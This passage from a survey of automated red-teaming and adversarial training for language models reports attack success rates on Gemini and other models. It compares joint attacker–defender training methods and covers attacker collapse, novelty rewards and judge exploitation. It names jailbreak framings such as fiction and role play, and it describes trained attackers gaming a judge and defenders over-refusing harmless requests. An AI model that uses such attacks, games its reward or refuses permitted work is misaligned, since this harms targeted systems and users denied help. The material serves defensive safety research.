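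The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made some attacks easier, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. The training could therefore have had a larger effect than the table shows. They report no noticeable loss of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked alongside other leading models on a public leaderboard, though a leaderboard ranking cannot show the effect of one part of the training.

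### Replayed attacks and adapted attacks

Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded in 92% of attempts against the old model but succeeded in only 18% against the new one. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there, even though the test seemed demanding because it used five tools absent from training.

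Adaptation does not explain the whole difference between 18% and TAP's 94.6%, because the two tests also used different tools, and the replay averaged over many attacks while the adapted tests reported only the best text from each search. But a real attacker would also use the best text available. The problem extends well beyond Gemini. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences tested on fixed attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

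Replayed attacks are still worth running because they sometimes beat adapted ones. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each, and found that the replayed attack, developed on the undefended model, did better than the adapted one in 8 of the 24 cases. They suspect that these defences misled the attacker's search, much as gradient masking does.

The most effective protection against TAP in the calendar tests was a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning is a drawback when users want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think it may be overfitted to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one harmful action. They recommend combining adversarial training with protections outside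 the model.

All of these tests are limited because no method of attack was held out from training. The texts used to attack Gemini 2.5 were new, but they came from the same three algorithms that had supplied its training data.

### Later evidence on Gemini

Two months later, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compared the two preceding generations. Actor-Critic and Beam Search worked less well on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, but TAP's already very high success rate rose by 16.2%. As with Gemini 2.5, better resistance to one kind of attack did not guarantee better resistance to another.

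Later outside tests do not show steady improvement. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, measured attack success rates of 23.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20.2% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 41.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. The Gemini 3 Flash Preview figure comes from only 94 attempts, too few to distinguish it from the 2.5 Flash figure, and Flash-Lite is a lighter model than the other two.

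In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reveal every secret in its prompt within ten rounds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually revealed theirs too. The only defence that held was a separate program that checked each reply before the user saw it. No secrets leaked past it in 15,000 attacks.

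### The gap between rounds

In all of these loops, the attacker targets a version of the defender that training will soon replace. In the Gemini replay, more than four in five attacks no longer worked after one retraining. A developer who kept using the old collection would mostly train on attacks the defender could already resist, and the data would lack TAP's new wordings.

Shorter rounds reduce this problem. Howe and colleagues retrained after every 200 new attacks, so the attacker was never far behind. MART's attacker was still effective after the defender's first update, partly because it wrote new prompts each time instead of reusing old ones. But frequent rounds require frequent searches, and a strong search can be slow. Beam Search needed about 125,000 queries to find its best calendar text against Gemini 2.0.

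An attacker trained on a different model raises a similar difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker had trained against Claude models. The tests also replayed recorded sessions from the point of attack onward, which can make a different model behave unexpectedly. The report therefore advises caution when comparing models. A model could look safe partly because the attacker had never learned its weaknesses.

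One advantage of the gap is that it also gives the attacker a stable target. A search like Beam Search makes a small change, measures the effect, and keeps or discards the change. If the defender changed during the search, it would be unclear whether a better score came from the attacker's change or the defender's. A frozen defender also lets developers repeat a test, compare versions and check whether the new one still resists older attacks.

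The pause between rounds gives people time to look at the data. Gemini's developers could discard replies that failed to do what the user had asked, and Ge and colleagues could adjust their method when a round produced too few good answers. Human checks can also catch an automated judge's mistakes before the defender learns from them. Ge and colleagues' human raters, for example, found a much smaller improvement than the automated judge did. OpenAI shortened the pause for GPT-5.6 by generating attacks during the model's training, which presumably leaves less time for such checks.

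## Language-model attackers and defenders trained together

The gap between rounds almost disappears if the attacker and defender learn together, each adapting to the other every few training steps. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI used self-play at production scale in training GPT-5.6. The groups disagree about whether one model can play both roles and whether the attacker's reward should be the exact opposite of the defender's. They also differ in how much they prepare the attacker before joint training begins.

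### Microsoft's three stages

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) prepared the attacker in two stages before training the defender.

1. The attacker trains alone on single messages. It receives a harmful goal and writes one prompt, and a frozen defender, GPT-4.1, replies.
2. The attacker trains alone on conversations of up to three turns. It reads each reply before writing its next message, and the conversation ends early if an attack clearly succeeds.
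3. The attacker and a new defender, Qwen2.5-7B, train in alternation. Each learns for ten steps while the other stays frozen, for up to 500 steps in all.

The second stage produced stronger attackers, but it is unknown whether it would also produce stronger defenders, because the defenders in the published results trained only against single-message attackers.

The first stage of training made the attackers much more successful. With instructions but no training, Qwen2.5-14B got a harmful reply from GPT-4.1 on 23.3% of test goals with a single message. After the first stage, it succeeded on 79.1%. When it could send up to five messages, the training raised its success rate from 59.1% to 90.0%. An untrained version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed succeeded on only 52.5% of goals over several messages, slightly fewer than the ordinary untrained version.

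### Learning from a group of attempts

All three stages use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same goal (eight in the single-message stage), and a judge scores each one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

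Many older methods train a second network to predict the reward, but here the group's average does that job.

At first, a weak attacker often learns nothing from a group of eight attempts, because the defender refuses them all and each scores zero. The attacker needs denser rewards, meaning scores that distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore use GPT-4.1 as a judge to give up to three separate scores.

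The attack reward is based on the defender's reply. The judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the reply serves the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and combines the ratings as a(c + d)/200. Ratings of 8, 6 and 4 give 0.4, while a refusal that does not serve the goal at all gives 0. The prompt reward measures whether the attacker's message keeps to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and is coherent. Attackers that reason before writing also get a thinking reward, which drops to zero if the model decides against the task while reasoning. One such attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, was reluctant to attack before training and had a success rate of 0%. The reluctance disappeared after about ten training steps, and the success rate eventually reached 79.1% with single messages.

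Adding the scores can hide the most important one. In this invented group of four attempts, the attack reward has a weight of 1 and the prompt reward has a weight of 0.5, as in the Microsoft training.

| Attempt | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Weighted sum | Sum after standardising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
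| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

Only the fourth attempt got anything harmful from the defender. Simply adding the prompt and attack rewards ranks the first attempt highest, though it was well written but failed, because prompt rewards vary more than attack rewards. Standardising each reward within the group before adding them ranks the fourth attempt highest. Bullwinkel and colleagues took this technique, called GDPO, from another 2026 paper.

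### How safe the defender became

Half of each batch of defender training starts from harmful goals, which the attacker turns into prompts. The defender's reward for these is 1 minus the attack reward. The other half is ordinary harmless requests, for which the defender is rewarded for relevant and detailed answers. The table compares the untrained defender with defenders trained against a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter attacker. WildJailbreak, HarmBench and WildGuardTest are standard test collections, DAN is a set of jailbreaks that circulated online, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Linux process.

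| Test | Untrained | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that succeeded | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeeded | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, attacks that succeeded | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, attacks that succeeded | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
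| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 31.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Training against the stronger attacker made the defender safer, though each result comes from a single run. The defender also became more cautious, refusing 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.8%. This is a substantial drawback, even though general ability hardly changed. The DAN attacks remained the hardest to resist, perhaps because the attacker came to rely on a few fictional framings.

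Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated the training from three random starts. The table gives average attack success rates, with standard deviations.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Simple sum of rewards | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Alternating every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
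| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

Skipping the attacker's preparation hurt results the most on all three tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so an untrained attacker soon falls behind and leaves the defender with few failures to learn from. This fits the argument that learning from rewards works best when success is uncertain. But results varied widely between runs, and three runs are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

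The simple sum of rewards probably hurt the defender indirectly. Each group of defender attempts has only one reward, so no other reward can drown it out, and changing how rewards are combined mainly affects what the attacker learns. Alternating every step made little difference on WildJailbreak, so turn length may matter less than the attacker's preparation.

### Four other designs

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model first rewrites a request as an attacker, then answers the rewritten request as a defender. It reasons in each role without showing that reasoning to its opponent. A separate judge labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

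Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also uses one model. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1. To prevent forgetting, the system stores cases in which either role did badly and chooses which to replay by

$$(1 - r) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

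where r is the latest reward on the case, n is how often the system has replayed it, and N is the number of stored cases. With 80 cases in the store, one with a reward of 0.25 that has never been replayed scores 3.71. A worse failure, with a reward of 0, scores only 1.99 after eight replays. AlphaStar's default rule would keep returning to the worst failure, whereas this one first tries the cases it has neglected. A case leaves the store once its reward reaches 0.5.

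*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender as separate models at the same time. A judge picks the better of two attempts, because language models compare answers more reliably than they assign scores. Training then makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the other. Each model's attempts come from a copy that uses a running average of its recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

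Like the Microsoft schedule, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) prepares the attacker first, but it does so by having the attacker imitate a pool of 8,800 known attacks. These use 20 rewriting strategies, such as role play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied reasoning that might lead from each plain request to its disguised version. The pool also includes harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. This imitation stage was necessary because an ordinary Llama model often refused to write attacks. The attacker and defender then take turns training with GRPO, on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests.

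| Design | Models | Attacker's main reward | Attacker's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One | Opposite of the defender's | None |
| Safety Self-Play | One | Opposite of the defender's | None |
| AdvGame | Two | Makes the defender treat harmful requests as harmless, and the reverse | None |
| MAGIC | Two | Opposite of the defender's | Imitates known attacks |
| Microsoft | Two | Opposite on harmful goals, plus prompt quality | Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 |

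Four of the five studies tested a Qwen2.5-7B defender on WildJailbreak. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests that the defender answered, before and after training.

| Design | Untrained | Self-RedTeam in the same study | New method | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% | – | 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
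| AdvGame | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 85.9% | not retested | 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

Scores for the same untrained model differ by up to 17 points between studies, largely because the studies used different judges, so each method is best compared with the starting point in its own study. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam scores from Paulus and colleagues. They report that their own defender answers 95.6% of XSTest requests and AdvGame's answers 81.2%, a gap that comes mostly from differences in measurement. The untrained model scored 95.6% in their tests and 82.4% in those of Paulus and colleagues, so their training left the score unchanged and AdvGame lowered it by about one point.

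Safety Self-Play used other tests, including PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting its request after seeing the replies. On Qwen2.5-7B, Safety Self-Play reduced PAIR's success rate from 80.4% to 2.4%, compared with 3.1% under the strongest rival defence and 12.1% under MART.

### One model or two?

Using one model as both attacker and defender pulls the same weights in opposite directions, which Wen and colleagues call a gradient conflict. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted must be unsafe as a defender, and that sharing weights may teach the attacker to refuse its task.

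Supporters of sharing one model between the two roles think a model is well placed to find its own weaknesses. Sharing also takes less compute, since only one model needs training. Liu and colleagues deal with the opposing signals by standardising each role's rewards separately, which they found important for good performance.

The most direct test favours using one model as both attacker and defender. When Wang and colleagues replaced the single model in Safety Self-Play with two models that still trained against each other, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.4% to 6.9% and GCG's from 1.7% to 5.8%. Attack success rose similarly on Llama 3. Part of the gap might arise because a shared model trains on data from both roles. The paper also reports two different figures (5.1% and 10.1%) for what appears to be the same result on another model, so small differences may be unreliable.

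AdvGame's ablations point to causes other than separate models for its large lead over Self-RedTeam. Scoring answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs raised its WildJailbreak attack success rate from 8.5% to 30.8%. Generating attempts with the newest weights instead of the running average raised it to 49.5%, worse than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%, even though the two models were still separate. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and numerical scores. It beat Self-RedTeam clearly on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%) but only slightly on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%), and it still differed in its judge and its reward. MAGIC's comparison with Self-RedTeam also doesn't isolate the effect of separate models, and the ablations Wen and colleagues describe do not include a shared model.

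A model trained as both attacker and defender can learn to write deceptive requests and still refuse to answer them, so making it a more capable attacker does not necessarily make it an unsafe defender. But anyone who releases the model also releases its attacker. The attacker trained through Safety Self-Play succeeded on 59% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, so a user who could get the model to play that role would have a useful tool against other systems.

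### Must the rewards be opposites?

Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because it leads to a guarantee that the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and any safe reply, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

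The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the response safe. The proof also assumes the defender can always refuse, so the defender may over-refuse unless the reward discourages it. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible even to prompts the attacker would never send.

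Paulus and colleagues object that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal, the defender loses, so the attacker wins without finding a safety problem. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker its own goals. On a harmful request, the attacker wins if the defender complies. On a harmless one, it wins if the defender deflects by offering safe information on a related subject instead of answering.

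The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to AdvGame's own pairwise judge. Suppose harmfulness and refusal each count for one point in Self-RedTeam, and the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. On a harmful request, the defender then gets 2 for refusing, −2 for a harmful answer and 0 for gibberish, so the attacker gains something by causing gibberish, but less than by causing a harmful answer. On a harmless request, gibberish earns the defender the full 2 points, so the attacker has no reason to cause it. The weakness on harmless requests is that the defender gets no more reward for a good answer than for a useless one.

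No ablation in these studies' tables changes only the zero-sum reward. MAGIC kept opposite rewards for harm and refusal and still cut successful attacks sharply, so opposite rewards do not seem to prevent a large improvement.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Three of the studies also trained a defender without a learning attacker. In AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%, a smaller effect than changing the judge or the averaging. For a 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, training on fixed attacks gave a rate of 50.5%, compared with 37.2% for self-play, but the two methods were about equal on DAN.

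In MAGIC the pattern reversed. The defender trained against a frozen attacker let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5%. Starting with an unprepared attacker gave the lowest attack success rate, 8.0%, but also led to more refusals than the full method. In this study, a strong and changing attacker seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although more attacks got through. This result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that preparation lowers attack success. A safety score alone is a poor way to compare schedules because it doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

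### Keeping the defender helpful

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all let the attacker disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the defender loses if it refuses whatever looks suspicious. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also check that the attacker has preserved the request's intent. Otherwise the attacker could turn a harmless request into a harmful one and win when the defender rightly refused.

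Microsoft's defender gets harmless requests in their original form, so it has less practice with harmless requests that resemble attacks. This may explain why it lost ten points on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and only two on XSTest.

A model can avoid refusals and still give poor answers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that self-play cut the win rate in a test of general answer quality from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary examples brought the win rate back up to 38.1%, but raised the WildJailbreak attack success rate from 27.2% to 37.2%. They also found that Llama 3.1 answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests with the full method, but only 52.8% without private reasoning.

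Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals and has no reward for helpfulness. Its Qwen2.5-7B defender refused 25.3% of safe requests on the OR-Bench test. The four rival defences refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model, so how much training increased refusals is unknown. The defender's general-knowledge score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

### Tests against attackers that adapt

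The Microsoft study tested its defenders only on standard attack sets. Liu, Paulus, Wen and their colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the finished defender. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. X-Teaming uses several language models to plan and carry out a conversation.

| Design | PAIR | TAP | GCG | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5% → 18.5% | not given | not given | 88.0% → 80.0% |
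| AdvGame | 45.0% → 7.2% | 48.8% → 10.0% | 61.6% → 25.3% | not given |
| MAGIC | 44.4% → 25.3% | 63.8% → 35.6% | 43.9% → 11.3% | 94.9% → 85.4% |

AdvGame did best against readable attacks, the only kind it trained on. The defenders improved little against long conversations because their training used only single messages. Safety Self-Play tests its defender with PAIR, TAP and GCG, but does not make clear whether it ran these attack searches against the finished defender or reused attacks made for another model.

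PAIR, TAP and GCG follow fixed search procedures, so they are a weaker test than a new attacker trained against the finished defender, as in the Go and Street Fighter experiments. None of the five studies reports testing against a newly trained attacker. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11.3% of goals with ten tries per goal, but it had trained alongside that defender. Microsoft's multi-turn attackers would have been good candidates for such a test, since they had already learned to beat GPT-4.1 on 90% of goals.

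## Learned attackers that repeat themselves or exploit the judge

Joint training teaches the defender something new only while the attacker keeps finding new attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few attacks that work, a problem called attacker collapse. The reward also depends on a judge, and if the judge makes mistakes, the attacker can learn to cause those mistakes instead of beating the defender.

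### Why rewarding success narrows the attacker

Suppose an attacker disguises half of its harmful requests as fiction, which works 40% of the time, and half as translation exercises, which work 30% of the time. The average success rate is 35%. Group-relative training compares each attempt with the average, so overall it makes fiction more likely and translation less likely. As fiction becomes more common, the average rises towards 40%, and translation falls further below it. Eventually the attacker writes only fiction, although translation still works 30% of the time. The defender then trains only on fiction, so training doesn't reveal that it is still vulnerable to translation.

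Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which in theory preserves some variety. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the ideal result of training with such a penalty:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here p(x) is the trained attacker's probability of writing attack x, p_ref(x) is the starting model's probability, r(x) is the attack's average reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the fiction in the example becomes e^(0.4/0.1 − 0.3/0.1) = e, or about 2.7, times as common as translation, so the attacker would still write translation exercises 27% of the time.

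Attackers usually narrow more than this. They learn mostly from the kinds of attacks they already write, so a rare or difficult kind may never appear often enough to earn a reward. For example, the attacker of Perez and colleagues produced many questions about being invisible. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes the extreme case, in which training converges on a single output.

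### Measuring the collapse

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the decline in attacker diversity during joint training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round had three steps.

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, or 1,536 in all. The defender answers, a classifier marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the attacker trains on the results with GRPO.
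2. The updated attacker writes a new set of attacks for the same behaviours and trains again.
3. The defender trains on pairs of answers. For up to 64 successful attacks, it learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. For 32 harmless requests, it learns to prefer its original answer to a refusal.

Unstable training can also make a model repetitive, so Tava added four safeguards to the attacker's updates to make the results easier to interpret. Dividing the loss by a constant stopped tokens in long attacks from counting for less. Each update used at most 512 attacks, and training skipped any update in which fewer than 64 attacks carried a learning signal. The learning rate rose gradually over the first four steps. Within an update, the loss gave no further benefit for moving a token's probability more than about 20% either way, which discouraged large changes.

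To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours kept out of training. A sentence encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour before and after training:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

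Here d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on behaviour b after u updates. A score of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which gives a score of 0.64.

Tava made three runs of 12 rounds, and the table gives their results in order. The success rates are for the first attack on each behaviour against the original, untrained defender. Before training, they were 4%, 0% and 0%.

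| After round | Diversity retention | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their diversity while becoming far more successful. In two runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, so a trainer who measured it only in the first few updates would have missed the later decline.

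Part of the measured loss came from attacks growing to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, because the encoder tends to produce more similar embeddings for longer texts. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. These scores still suggest a real loss, though its exact size is uncertain.

Hypothetical or fictional framings also rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the end of the first run, one kind of framing produced 79% of successes, while at the end of the third, four kinds each produced 17% to 32%. The two attackers had almost the same retention score, so the score alone can't show how many strategies an attacker still uses. For example, an attacker could use one framing for hacking requests and another for fraud, with little variety within either.

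The defender became only slightly more cautious, refusing at most two more of the 56 harmless test requests. But it did not keep up with the attacker, whose median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in its first three updates to 40% in its last three. One reason may be that each defender update used at most 96 pairs of answers, while the attacker could train on up to 1,024 attacks per round. If so, the defender learned too slowly to make the repeated attacks fail, and training did not push the attacker toward new ones.

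The experiment doesn't show what caused the collapse or how much it harmed the defender. Tava did not repeat the experiment with a frozen defender or without the safeguards, and did not test the trained defender on unfamiliar attacks. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing late results, which makes the statistical evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Varying the words or the strategy

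In the Microsoft study, an attacker trained with GRPO collapsed in a similar way, almost always presenting its request as part of a thriller or crime novel. This happened even when the attacker trained alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, so collapse does not require a changing defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped jointly training their defender once the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked overfitting it to the attacker's few strategies.

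Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. The first was a bonus for unpredictability in the first five tokens, where an attack usually sets out its framing. It raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but still hid every request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. When they increased the bonus by half, the attacks became incoherent. The second remedy rebalanced the training signal to keep entropy steady, but it did not noticeably change diversity or the success rate.

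These results suggest that a useful remedy has to reward different strategies, because an attacker can keep varying its wording without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies, and also suggest training against a varied set of defenders, as Wallace and colleagues did.

### Rewarding new attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI project, the attacker gets a higher reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. A language model first writes thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, the reward is roughly the success score multiplied by a novelty score, which is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. An attack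 with a success score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier attempt gets only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The attacker learned to raise its novelty score by padding attacks with irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty. In one version, they also removed the part of the similarity measure that reflected the topic, so the attacker had to change its style or tactics.

The table gives results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The figures for trained attackers are averages over three runs. The diversity score is based on the distance between attacks, and a higher score means more variety.

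| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 |
| Earlier novelty reward ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 |
| Varied goals, no novelty reward | 89% | 0.11 |
| Varied goals and novelty reward | 86% | 0.15 |
| Varied goals and reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 |

Training the attacker only for success removed almost all of the variety in its attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes this trade-off between success and variety as typical of automated methods, which often either repeat known strategies or produce new but ineffective attacks. Giving the attacker varied goals restored more diversity than adding a novelty reward on top did. On prompt injections, varied goals without the novelty reward kept a diversity score of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the prompted attacker,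 and raised the success rate from 2% to 32%.

A novelty reward is limited by how well it measures the difference between attacks. Beutel and colleagues thought the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform despite its higher score. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewards based on comparisons with past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. Beutel and colleagues did not train a defender on their attacks, so their results show that the attacks were more varied but not whether training on them makes a defender more robust.

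### Keeping an archive of different attacks

Rainbow Teaming, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, keeps attacks varied by storing them in a grid. The rows might be topics, such as fraud and violence, and the columns tactics, such as role play and misspelling. A language model rewrites a stored attack to fit a particular square. If a judge rates the new attack above the one already in that square, the new attack replaces it.

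Attacks compete only within their own square, so a very effective role-play attack can't displace a weaker misspelling attack. In the earlier example, translation would survive because it wouldn't compete with fiction. The defender's trainer can also draw examples evenly from every square of the archive.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the rows and columns, and nothing directs the method toward tactics that nobody listed. Beutel and colleagues note that it requires more manual choices about what counts as variety than theirs does. According to *DiveR-CT*, it also needed human-written attacks to fill the first squares, whereas reinforcement learning can start without them.

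### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues retrain the defender during the attacker's training so that the attacker stops earning rewards for attacks it has already found. Their 1.5-billion-parameter attacker trains for 5,000 steps, and after every 1,000 the defender learns to refuse all the successful attacks found so far. The attacker then returns to its starting point, with its stored attacks cleared, and searches again. AlphaStar's exploiters also started over, for much the same reason.

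This creates a schedule without anyone having to rank attacks by difficulty. The attacker finds the easiest attacks first, the defender learns to refuse them, and then only harder attacks earn a reward. Diversity rose with each round and levelled off after about five rounds. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes a simpler version, which withholds the reward for prompts already found.

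At the end, Yun and colleagues train a final defender on attacks from all the rounds, so that it doesn't depend on the order of the attacks. Their method uses GFlowNets, a training technique that tries to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of only finding the best one. The table compares defenders trained on attacks from different attackers. It shows the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that the classifier judged to have drawn a harmful answer, averaged over four defender models.

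| Defender's training attacks | Success-only attacker | Novelty-rewarded attacker | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Success-only attacker | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty-rewarded attacker | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Every trained defender resisted the kind of attack it had trained on, but only those trained with Active Attacks resisted all four kinds, which shows that the others overfit. Retraining the defender added less than 6% to the training time. Training on attacks collected against one small model also protected nine other models of up to 70 billion parameters, keeping attack success rates below 3% for the same set of attackers.

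Yun and colleagues' headline improvement, from 0.07% to 31.28%, compares different attackers against different defenders. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained with Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained with GFlowNet. Both figures come from one small model. As is common, the tests did not include a new attacker trained against the finished defender. The attacks were single questions of at most 20 tokens, far simpler than the jailbreaks in the Microsoft study.

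### When the judge awards false wins

Some of the attacks Yun and colleagues list look harmless. One asks about the standard treatment for tetanus, and the classifier counted the answer as unsafe specialist advice. A defender that learns to refuse such questions becomes less useful without becoming safer. Yun and colleagues found no loss on six tests of general ability, but none of them measures over-refusal.

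False wins also distort the schedule. Suppose an attacker's genuine attacks succeed 10% of the time, while a certain kind of harmless question fools the judge 50% of the time. Training then favours the harmless questions because they are rewarded more often. The measured success rate climbs towards 50% while the real one falls towards zero. The attacker would appear to be getting stronger, and a schedule tied to the measured rate would move to the next stage even though the defender had faced nothing harder.

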